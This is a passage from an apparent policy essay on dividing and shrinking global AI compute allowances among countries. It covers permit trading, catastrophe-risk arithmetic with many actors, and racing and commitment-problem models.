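| Largest permitted training run | No, every country gets the same limit | It can stop new runs, but models it has already trained remain |
| Stock of AI chips | Yes | Yes, by retiring or exporting chips |
| Training compute per year | Yes | Yes, by stopping runs |
| Compute per year for running models | Yes, but users and servers may be in different countries | Yes, by serving fewer requests |
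| Access to finished models | No, many people can use one model | Sharing access costs the leader none of its own |

A ceiling on single training runs is the same for every country from the first day, so no convergence period is needed, but it doesn't make countries equally capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes methods that improve a trained model by using more compute while it answers, and a country with more chips can use these methods more heavily. Joel Christoph warns in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article from February 2026, that developers could also split a large job into pieces that each stay under the limit.

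Chip stocks are easier to divide, but negotiators would have to decide which chips count. *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends how governments could slow AI down, starts with specialised chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan might add consumer chips, or have manufacturers redesign them so that they cannot train AI, if production seemed likely to roughly double.

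Yearly training compute is a flow, like emissions. A country could use its whole allowance on one run, so this unit would also need a limit on the size of each run. Most countries also start with less under this unit than under any other. In a chart that Dror Poleg built from Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all of the compute used to train frontier models.

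Compute for running models is closest to the everyday benefits of AI. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer 2.5 billion prompts a day, about as much as it takes to train a leading model. But a data centre in Virginia may answer a question from a clinic in Kenya, and negotiators would have to decide whether that counts against the American or the Kenyan allowance. The same chips can also be used to train models.

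Whichever unit governments choose, a leading country keeps its know-how. It can retire chips and stop training runs, but its engineers still know how to build frontier models and its companies still have the models they have trained. Another country with the same number of chips would therefore remain less capable for years.

### Who would hold the entitlement?

Entitlements could be counted per state, since states sign treaties, but equal shares would be strange. If each of the UN's 193 members had the same share, the United States and Tuvalu would each get about half a percent, and the EU's 27 members would get 14 percent between them. T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks that advised the G20 in 2024, wants every country to be able to build a strong domestic AI economy, but it does not propose shares. It recommends shared regional facilities because it accepts that large investments in compute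 are not feasible everywhere.

Pooling could make small entitlements worth much more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that European and other "bridge powers" outside the United States and China could probably produce frontier models in the next few years if they coordinated their compute. It adds that keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take far more investment. A cap that stopped the frontier from advancing would remove the need to keep up.

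Equal shares per person, the rule in contraction and convergence, adjust for countries' populations. The world has only about one H100-equivalent for every 480 people, so individuals could hardly use their shares themselves. Their governments would hold the chips, and people would at best receive money. That money could matter a great deal in an economy where AI can do all essential work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect nearly all income in such an economy to go eventually to the owners of physical capital such as compute and robots. They favour giving everyone a part of that income, through shared ownership or a basic income funded by taxes on capital. If they are right, governments would be bargaining over a large part of their future national income.

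Shares in proportion to national income would suit the leaders better. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so it would end up with about 25 percent of the compute, compared with 4 percent under equal shares per person. Supporters could argue that a larger economy has more work for AI to do. But if compute makes countries richer, this rule would partly reward those that had it first.

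Companies now own most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. Equal shares per company would be easy to abuse, because a company could register ten subsidiaries and claim ten shares. If equality is the aim, the most workable arrangement is probably to give states entitlements in proportion to their populations and let each state pass them on to its companies.

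### A ten-year example

The schedule below is only an illustration, and no government or author is known to have proposed it. It starts from rounded compute shares for spring 2025 and moves in a straight line over ten years to approximate population shares, which are held fixed. The 5 percent compute share for the rest of the world comes from MUFG.

| Year | United States | China | EU | Rest of the world |
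|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 15.4% | 5.2% | 18.6% |
| 5 | 39.5% | 16% | 5.5% | 39% |
| 8 | 18.2% | 16.6% | 5.8% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 4% | 17% | 6% | 73% |

The United States gives up 71 percentage points, and 68 of them go to countries with almost no AI compute today. By year 5 these countries are entitled to nearly eight times their original share, whether or not they have the electricity, engineers and money to use it. The American entitlement in year 10 is about a sixth of the share that Google alone holds now.

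China's share hardly changes, because its share of the world's compute is already close to its share of the world's population. But the ratio of China's entitlement to the American one rises 21-fold, from a fifth to more than four, and China overtakes the United States in the ninth year.

China's small gain depends on the starting estimate. In Epoch AI's newer count of where chips have gone, China has about 10 percent, so it would gain 7 points. If it started from the roughly 5 percent that Chinese companies own, its share would more than triple. Unlike under a freeze, the choice of estimate would affect only the transition, because the final shares depend on population alone.

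### Better algorithms require a falling total

The schedule so far divides a constant amount of physical compute, which would not hold AI capability constant. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If this efficiency triples every year, 100 chips next year can do the training that takes 300 today. To keep effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) at its present level, the physical total has to fall to a third of its size every year:

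physical allowance(t) = share(t) × starting total ÷ g^t

Here g is the yearly gain in efficiency and t is the number of years since the start. The table applies this to the ten-year example, starting from a world total of 100 units. The last column repeats the calculation for a tenfold gain.

| Year | World total, g = 3 | United States, g = 3 | Rest of the world, g = 3 | Rest of the world, effective compute | Rest of the world, g = 10 |
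|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 22.6 | 3.9 | 11.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 18.6 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0.94 | 25.4 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 39 | 0.0004 |

With a threefold gain, the rest of the world's physical allowance falls from the first year, even though its share more than doubles that year. Its effective compute still rises, because each remaining unit does three times as much. By year 5 these countries have nearly eight times as much effective compute as at the start, but 97 percent less physical compute. A government would have to explain to its voters why it was switching off almost all its chips after winning a much larger share.

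The rest of the world's physical allowance would rise in the first year only if efficiency grew less than about 2.4-fold. Under the newer count by destination, countries outside the United States and China start with 18 percent. Their share would therefore grow by a smaller proportion, and their physical allowance would fall by more than half in the first year.

If the cap started at Stanford HAI's estimate of 17.1 million H100-equivalents and shrank to offset threefold gains every year, after a decade it would allow 290 for the whole world, of which the United States could have 12. No government would accept that as a limit on all AI chips. The same contraction would be far less severe if it applied only to training, because everyone could keep using their chips to run existing models. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP on single runs would fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after a year, but a ceiling of this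 kind isn't divided into national shares that could converge. Yearly training compute is the only one of the five units that governments could both divide and cut this quickly without shutting down ordinary use.

### How fast does efficiency improve?

Threefold is near the low end of current estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, "possibly even ten times or more". It also says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

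Estimates based on more recent models are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put results from 38 tests on a single scale and found faster gains than earlier work had. The estimates in their appendix range from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but they call these figures unreliable. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. The older threefold figure covers 2012 to 2023 and focuses on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, whereas MIRI also includes improvements from later stages.

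MIRI measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which is the relevant rate for a cap that holds capability constant. Its figure may still be too high, because some of the recent gains probably come from training small models on the answers of stronger ones, and those gains would slow if nobody built stronger models. But even at the bottom of MIRI's range, the rest of the world's allowance in the example would fall from 5 units to 0.7 in a year. With tenfold gains, the allowance for the whole world would be fewer than two H100s after seven years.

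The table also assumes that everyone gets the same gain from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that this progress has been much smaller for small training runs. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000-fold. No national programme would be that small, since one H100 can perform 10^16 operations in well under a minute. But if gains grow with scale, a laggard's effective compute would rise by less than the table shows.

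Slowing research would help laggards more than any change in the convergence formula. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes from an alternative in which governments ban AI research and progress slows at least tenfold. If a threefold yearly gain slowed tenfold, the physical total would have to fall by only about 10 percent a year. The rest of the world's allowance would then rise from 5 units to about 25 by year 8. The reviewer doubts that a ban and a taboo would slow research that much without "fairly massive and intrusive" surveillance.

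### Tradable permits

A permit market would let entitlement holders sell what they do not use. Two proposals from early 2026 borrow this idea from emissions trading, though neither gives countries equal shares.

Bornstein and Bedi would limit the electric power that companies use to run models for consumers. They leave training out because they think a cap on it would be unrealistic and would harm research. Each large company gets free allowances according to a formula:

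allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the amount of computing the company does. The benchmark is the power an efficient company would need for each unit of computing, and regulators can use the assistance factor to reward or penalise a company. Suppose a company does 1,000 units of computing, the benchmark is 2 units of power for each, and the assistance factor is 1. It receives 2,000 allowances. If it needs only 1.5 units of power for each unit of computing, it has 500 allowances left to sell or save for later years. If it needs 2.5, it has to buy 500 more.

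Bornstein and Bedi claim that this would reduce computing and emissions and give small, efficient companies a new source of income. The design has a serious flaw as a safety cap, because allowances grow with output. If every company doubles its computing, the total number of allowances doubles. They expect the benchmark to fall each year and total computing to fall with it, but total computing may not fall if output grows faster than efficiency.

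Their mathematical model is more useful here than the proposal itself. A company weighs better performance against the cost of computing, and it chooses

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

where x is the computing it does, a is the cost per unit, b is the permit price and k describes how quickly performance improves with more computing. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, a company does 10 units when there are no permits. If permits cost 0.03, it does 5. The number of free permits it received does not appear in the formula. A company with a large allowance computes exactly as much as one with a small allowance, and the only difference is how many permits it sells or has to buy.

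Christoph would cap training instead. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and limit the total compute for them in each period. Developers would need permits, and independent evaluators would raise or lower the number required for each run according to the risk. If a careful developer had a multiplier of 0.5 and a careless one a multiplier of 2, a run of 10 units would require 5 permits from the careful developer and 20 from the careless one. He argues that this would reward companies for investing in safety and direct scarce compute to its most valuable uses. But if every developer had a multiplier of 0.5, 100 permits would allow 200 units of training, so the number of permits would not fix the total compute used.

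Under Christoph's plan, permit auctions would pay for audits, testing facilities and other safety work in poorer countries that lack them. He is cautious about the comparison with carbon markets, noting that compute is not itself a harm and that monitoring could become a tool for government surveillance.

National caps come closest to entitlements in *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project calls a recommendation and not a prediction. According to the review, participating countries would limit the growth of their robot and compute production to fourfold a year, with tradable permits. This would slow growth without freezing it, and the United States could still have 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. The reviewer sees no obvious way to divide the robot permits, because equal shares per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to shares based on existing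 holdings. The interests are reversed for compute, where the United States leads, so each government would want one rule for robots and the opposite rule for chips.

### Selling the headroom back

If countries behaved like the companies in Bornstein and Bedi's model, a convergence schedule with free trade would move money but leave the compute where it was. If the rest of the world used only 10 of its 73 units in year 10 of the example, ignoring contraction, the world as a whole would use 37 units without trade. With trade, the United States could buy the 63 unused units and use 67 in total, not far below the 75 it started with.

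The payments could be large. One unit is about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose a yearly permit for one H100-equivalent cost $10,000, a third of the price Bornstein and Bedi give for the chip. The United States would then pay about $108 billion a year, roughly a sixth of the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies will spend on building compute clusters this year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But the selling countries would receive only about $18 a year per person.

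Whether this is a good result depends on why a country wanted the entitlement. A government that needs money for clinics gets some, but one that wants to stop depending on foreign models is no better off. Trade also increases total computing by letting buyers use permits that would otherwise have gone unused, just as selling Kyoto's surplus allowances, known as "hot air", could have increased emissions. A treaty could reduce both problems by limiting sales. If the rest of the world could sell no more than half its entitlement, the United States could reach at most 40.5 units.

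### Does a chip count where it stands?

A company from a leading country can avoid buying permits by building in a country with spare allowance. Suppose an American company opens a data centre of 30 units in India. If chips count toward the allowance of the country where they are located, those units use up India's allowance and none of America's, even though the American company controls them. The world total stays the same, so this is not the kind of leakage that weakened Kyoto, but control of chips converges less than the national totals do.

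Bornstein and Bedi worry about "AI leakage", in which companies relocate to avoid paying for allowances, and would prevent it by giving the allowances away. Free allowances would not help here, because a leader's allowance shrinks whether or not its companies pay for it.

The Carnegie Endowment notes that Gulf states already compete for developers by offering energy and capital. Equal shares per person would put them in a weak position, since the United Arab Emirates has only about 0.1 percent of the world's people, while India has nearly 18 percent. Companies looking for spare allowance would have to go to populous countries, even where electricity is less reliable. The host countries might gain little. In the model Growiec and colleagues use, income from foreign-owned capital and AI leaves the country, so to keep some of it a host would need to tax the data centre or own part of it.

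The alternative is to assign compute to whoever controls it. Ownership is a poor guide to control because OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from other companies, as Epoch AI points out. A better rule would assign each chip to the country whose company uses it. Christoph notes that cloud providers already track use by the hour, so the records exist. But a customer can hide behind a shell company, and inspectors would need access to data centres in other countries. One technical solution is chips that foreign governments can monitor or shut down remotely, but T20 Brasil rejects these as an infringement of sovereignty unless countries agree to them for narrow, high-risk uses.

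A treaty could apply both rules, so that each chip counts against the allowances of both the country where it stands and the country whose company controls it. An American company could then not escape a shrinking American allowance by putting its chips in India. Some rule of this kind seems necessary for an agreement meant to equalise control over AI. But it would discourage foreign companies from building in poorer countries, many of which could not use their new entitlements without that investment.

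## Does letting laggards grow make a freeze less safe?

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so the EU could let Portugal emit more as long as Germany emitted less. Some dangers of AI don't depend on total compute in the same way. If developers anywhere lose control of a sufficiently capable system, everyone may suffer, however little compute other countries have. The danger of misuse depends largely on how many people can get hold of a dangerous system. Moving entitlements from a leader to laggards could therefore make the world more or less safe even if total compute stayed the same.

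### When one failure is enough

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some public goods depend on the smallest contribution rather than the total. His example was a low-lying island where each landowner builds one stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so extra height elsewhere is useless.

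Scott Barrett applied this idea to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Cutting emissions depends on total effort, so one country can make up for another that does less. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because the virus could have spread again from the last country that had it. Barrett also described mutual restraint, in which countries provide a shared good by all refraining from something, such as testing nuclear weapons.

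A freeze on dangerous AI requires mutual restraint and is only as strong as its weakest link. If one country builds a system that nobody can control, the others cannot compensate by staying further below the limit. But some harms from AI grow with the total amount of computing, including electricity use and probably routine online fraud. Transferring compute between countries changes those harms little.

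### How risk grows with the number of actors

Let p(c) be the chance that one actor (a country or a company) with capability c causes a catastrophe in a given year. If the actors' failures are independent of each other, the chance of at least one catastrophe among n actors is

P = 1 − (1 − p(c₁)) × (1 − p(c₂)) × … × (1 − p(cₙ))

The product is the chance that every actor gets through the year safely. If each actor's yearly risk is 2 percent, the combined risk is about 4 percent for two actors and 18 percent for ten. If each actor's risk is 0.1 percent, the combined risk for ten is only about 1 percent, which is lower than the risk from a single actor at 2 percent. These percentages are invented, since nobody can measure p, but they show that the care actors take can matter more than their number.

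Independence is a strong assumption. AI developers use similar methods, so one undiscovered flaw could affect all of them. If all ten actors would fail in the same years for the same reason, the total risk is 2 percent, and the other nine actors add no risk. If half of each actor's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total risk for ten actors is about 10.5 percent. Competition can also push the risk above what the formula gives. Suppose both developers test less once a second one enters, and each one's risk rises from 2 to 3 percent. The total risk is then almost 6 percent instead of 4.

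Two economic models from autumn 2026 make opposite assumptions about whether a second actor adds danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that danger depends only on how far the most capable firm is above a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances, so a follower that reaches the leader's level adds no danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) sums the dangers from two countries and assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

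Even in Gan's model, a second country adds little risk when the leader is developing at full speed. With illustrative numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if the leader has no rival and 80 percent if it races a follower six months behind. The increase is small because Gan assumes that the first country to reach superhuman AI ends the danger from both, for instance by defending everyone against other systems. Without that assumption, the follower still goes through its own dangerous period. After a two-year joint pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent with the assumption and 79 percent without it.

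Fudenberg and Koh's approach suits dangers that the technology poses no matter who develops it. Gan's seems more realistic for accidents, theft and misuse, because these depend on how well each country tests and guards its systems.

### Converging on which level?

A convergence schedule could bring laggards up to the leader's level or bring everyone to a lower common level. Take country A with 100 units and country B with 20, and suppose for the moment that capability follows directly from the number of units. The yearly risk then depends on how p rises:

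| Yearly risk at 20, 60 and 100 units | Freeze (100 and 20) | Both rise to 100 | Both converge on 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0.1%, 2% (danger rises steeply near the top) | 2% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.4%, 1.2%, 2% (danger rises in proportion) | 2.4% | 4% | 2.4% |
| 0%, 2%, 2% (danger begins before 60) | 2% | 4% | 4% |

In every row, convergence on the leader's level carries twice the risk posed by the leader alone. If only the most capable systems are dangerous, convergence on 60 units is much safer than a freeze, because it brings the only dangerous actor down to a safe level. If danger rises in proportion to capability, AI risk behaves like emissions, and how the total is divided hardly matters. If 60 units are already enough to build a dangerous system, convergence on 60 gives a second actor the ability to build one.

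The lower level is harder to reach than it looks in the table, because country A would still have its trained models after retiring 40 units of chips. Unless A also gave up its dangerous models, the world would have both A's old systems and B's new ones.

### Keeping everyone below a danger level

Laggards can grow under a freeze meant to keep every country below a danger level, as long as the ceiling is safely below that level. A laggard that catches up only reaches a capability the leader already has. But catching up reduces the laggard's safety margin. A country at 20 units has to grow fivefold to reach a ceiling of 100, which inspectors would probably notice, while a country already at 100 might exceed the ceiling with one undeclared training run. With ten countries at the ceiling, any of them could exceed it by accident or on purpose.

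Governments may also be unsure whether the ceiling itself is safe. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that systems at the ceiling are harmless, and a 10 percent chance that they give each actor a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year. One actor then creates a 2 percent risk in the first year, as before. Ten actors create a risk of about 9 percent, which is about half what it would be if their risks were independent, because all ten risks depend on whether the ceiling is safe.

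Waiting reduces this kind of risk. If the leader operates at the ceiling for five years without a catastrophe, the chance that the ceiling is dangerous falls from 10 percent to about 3.5 percent. If nine laggards then join the leader, the risk of a catastrophe among the ten in the following year is about 3 percent. It is therefore safer to let laggards reach an untested ceiling several years after the leader. Laggards might reasonably complain that this delay amounts to a freeze, although unlike a freeze it has an end date. The leader's good record is also weak evidence of how well another country would guard its models against thieves.

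### Keeping dangerous systems in few hands

Letting laggards catch up with the leader defeats the purpose of a freeze if the leader's systems are already dangerous. A government might accept one or two closely watched companies having a model that could cripple a power grid, but it would not want 50 countries to have one. Each additional holder is another possible attacker and another place criminals could steal the model from.

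Extra holders are a problem even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when several well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgement, the step is taken more often than is best, because the most optimistic actor decides for the whole group. Suppose that releasing a model to the public would be a mistake, and that each government with the model has a 5 percent chance of wrongly believing that release is safe. The chance of a release is then 5 percent with one government and about 40 percent with ten, if their errors are independent.

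"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that actors give weight to one another's judgement before acting alone. An AI agreement could apply this principle by requiring a joint decision before anyone releases a dangerous model or exceeds the cap. A laggard that grew within the agreement would then gain a capable system but not the right to decide alone what to do with it, although the rule could not physically stop the laggard from acting alone.

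*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, points out that they concede the historical record does not support their principle of deferring to the group. Deferring can block good initiatives as well as bad ones. But this objection is weaker for a step that nobody can undo, such as letting people download a dangerous model, because a group that wrongly waits can still change its mind.

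Many organisations might want to take part. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, in 37 countries, including several whose leaders dismissed safety concerns. Most of them probably never had enough compute to be dangerous, but a convergence schedule would give many countries more compute. If each of 72 actors posed a risk of only 0.1 percent a year, the combined risk would be about 7 percent a year.

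Dividing the same total among more developers could also make each of them less careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) shows that splitting an industry into more competitors moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Equal entitlements would split the world's compute in a similar way, unless countries pooled them.

Letting laggards catch up is safe only if the level everyone converges on would be harmless no matter who reached it. That could be true of an allowance of chips for running approved models, but not of a right to train a copy of the leader's most dangerous model.

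### Does a narrower gap reduce the pressure to race?

Governments may also want a freeze because they fear one country will gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on the rest. Convergence directly reduces this risk, since it is hard for one country to dominate others that have similar systems and amounts of compute.

A freeze already removes part of this danger, even if it leaves countries unequal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems at one level quickly help build the next, could rapidly widen the gap between competitors. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when developers are most likely to lose control of it. A cap that prevents such growth protects laggards whether or not they catch up. The leader could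 still run many more copies of its systems, for instance to break into other countries' networks, so equal shares of compute would add some protection.

The effect on racing is harder to predict. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

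Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up stops competing when these two values are equal, which gives the leader's safety level:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. At exact parity, nobody takes any precautions.

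More teams usually make the race more dangerous as well. With public capabilities between 0 and 1 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With capabilities between 0 and 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

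The model has no cap, so its result for a narrow lead is weaker evidence against convergence than it seems. Its teams race towards a prize that one of them will certainly win, whereas a working agreement keeps everyone away from that prize. The result is more relevant to what could happen if the agreement expired or collapsed. Countries that had converged would start the new race almost level, and the model implies that they would then have the least room for caution.

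*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about parity. In its model, two states each choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, they tend to race, because each sees a good chance of winning by cutting corners. When the gap is larger, the leader may be confident enough to pause while the laggard races. Both pause if both consider a loss of control bad enough, and a smaller advantage for the winner makes this outcome easier to reach. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

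However, fear of catastrophe may not stop near-equals from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes almost everything and a catastrophe hurts both sides, whoever causes it. In this model, greater danger does not deter racing, because a state that expects its rival to go ahead anyway gains little safety by holding back.

### When catching up makes a laggard more careful

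A laggard may also take more risks because it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. Each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

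A laggard that wants to compete has to use the most powerful version of its AI, while a state that has caught up can get the same performance from a version it has had more time to study. In one numerical example, the chance of disaster at each attempt is 11 percent for the laggard and 1 percent for the state that has caught up.

Whether a laggard uses the risky technology depends on how hostile it is and how well its less advanced technology works. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use the risky technology until it catches up, so a narrower gap is more dangerous. But a laggard that is both hostile and fairly capable cuts corners while it is behind, and in that case the shared risk falls when it catches up.

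In AI, this would set China apart from most other laggards. China is a rival of the United States and only months behind, so letting it catch up might make it more cautious. Most countries cannot build a frontier model at all, and helping them do so would create a danger that does not exist today. An extension to three states also gives some support to treating laggards differently. When enmity and the laggards' capability are in a middle range, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a single leader or a three-way tie.

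The model applies only loosely here, because its states decide when to deploy a technology and have no agreement that limits it. It has only three levels of knowledge, and knowledge grows at a fixed rate. Stafford and colleagues also focus on the least dangerous of the possible outcomes, which real governments may fail to reach.

Experimental evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weak. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a two-person race with a safe option and a faster, unsafe one. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, but this analysis was not planned in advance, and the effect was statistically significant in one full version of it (p = 0.048) and not in the other (p = 0.113). The opponent's last move predicted choices more reliably,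 since players often answered an unsafe choice with one of their own. In the game, unsafe players endangered only themselves, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm their rivals.

The closest arrangement to a freeze with a catch-up allowance is what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. A leader at the safety threshold advances only as fast as safety research does, while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. Both then advance at the rate of safety research. Letting the follower grow adds no danger in their model, because only the most capable firm affects the risk.

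If the danger is low, pacing cannot last because each firm earns more by racing, whatever the other does. In a middle range of danger, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one example, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down for a follower that will keep racing, and 0.3448 if it races at once, so it races. If the follower will also slow down, the leader does better by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a catch-up allowance could help sustain a freeze, provided the laggard stops at the ceiling.

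### How fast would laggards catch up under a uniform ceiling?

A uniform ceiling makes capabilities converge without any schedule, because the leader has to stop at the ceiling while the laggards can keep growing until they reach it. Copying is also usually cheaper than discovery. In a 1981 study of 48 products, the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues found that imitators spent about 65 percent as much as the original innovators on average, and took about 70 percent as long. AI laggards can also learn from the leaders' research and models, and each year better algorithms reduce the compute they need to reach the same ceiling.

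China trails by about seven months, but it would probably need longer than that to reach a fixed ceiling. Some of its progress comes from diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. In Gan's model, diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows, while the laggard's own research continues at the same speed. If u is the initial ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the laggard's own research, then

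catch-up time = lag × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If diffusion supplies 80 percent of the laggard's initial progress, u is about 4 and catching up takes twice the lag, or about 14 months for China. Catching up would take China about ten and a half months if diffusion supplies 58 percent, and about 21 months if it supplies 94 percent. With no diffusion, it would take seven months, the same as the original lag.

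Gan estimated these shares of diffusion from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a laggard four to eight months behind would need about 12 months to reach a leader that had stopped. The formula leaves out growth in the laggard's compute, which would shorten the catch-up time. Better protection of the leader's methods would lengthen it, but not by much. In a fuller version of the model that includes growing compute, halving the rate of diffusion adds about three months to the original 12. China would therefore probably reach a fixed ceiling within one or two years, early in the life of any long agreement.

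The gap in chips would take somewhat longer to close. If the American stock stopped growing and China's, about a seventh as large, grew at the recent world rate, the two would be level in about 20 months. China may not be able to grow its stock that fast while export controls limit its supply of advanced chips.

Countries with no frontier developer could get a model near the ceiling even sooner by running open-weight models. If developers kept releasing these about four months behind the best closed models, any country with enough chips could soon run near-frontier systems under a uniform ceiling. An agreement that aims to limit how many actors have dangerous systems would therefore need to restrict the release of models and guard against their theft, however it divided compute among countries.

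### Laggards outside the agreement

The best reply to these safety worries is that a laggard without room to grow inside the agreement may grow outside it, where nobody inspects its systems. India, for example, refused to join the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognized five nuclear-armed states and barred other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. India called the treaty discriminatory and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

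The risk formula shows roughly when the reply works. Suppose an inspected country at the ceiling has a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, a country frozen well below the ceiling has none, and one that leaves the agreement and races past the ceiling has a risk of 2 percent. With one leader and one frozen laggard, the total is 0.1 percent. Letting the laggard rise to the ceiling raises the total to 0.2 percent, while driving it out of the agreement raises the total to about 2.1 percent. If the allowance would keep the laggard in, it is safer than a freeze whenever the freeze has more than a 5 percent chance of driving the laggard out.

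The case for an allowance is weaker when there are many laggards. Letting nine of them rise to the ceiling brings the total to about 1 percent. If a freeze would drive out at most one of them, the allowance is safer than a freeze only when the chance of that one leaving exceeds about 45 percent.

China has the strongest safety case for an allowance, because it could continue frontier development outside an agreement. Most other laggards could not, at least for now, so their absence would add much less danger. An allowance for China alone could be easier to justify on safety grounds than equal entitlements for everyone. But it would be unfair, because it would reward a country for its ability to cause harm, and it would give other countries a reason to acquire the same ability. It would also protect people only if China stopped at the ceiling, even though it could by then overtake the United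 States.

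## Would leaders and laggards keep to a convergence schedule?

A convergence schedule weakens the leader relative to the laggard, on dates both know in advance. Political scientists have studied what governments do when they expect to weaken in this way, mostly to explain why some start wars. A government that expects to weaken may act early, while it still has the advantage, even if both sides would be better off keeping a deal.

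### The commitment problem

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational governments fight, since war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One answer is that they misjudge each other, because each has reasons to bluff. The other, called the commitment problem, is that they can find a good settlement but cannot bind themselves to keep it, because no higher authority can enforce it.

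Suppose a rising country promises another country that it will not use its future strength to demand more. Once the rising country is stronger, the other country will have to accept its new terms, so the rising country will have a strong reason to break the promise. The other country can foresee this and may attack first. According to Fearon, it may do so even if it does not expect to be attacked and has not misread the rising country's motives, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown ...".

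Germany's leaders feared the growth of Russian power in this way before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone knew that no one could hold it to the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, though he thinks it made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war.

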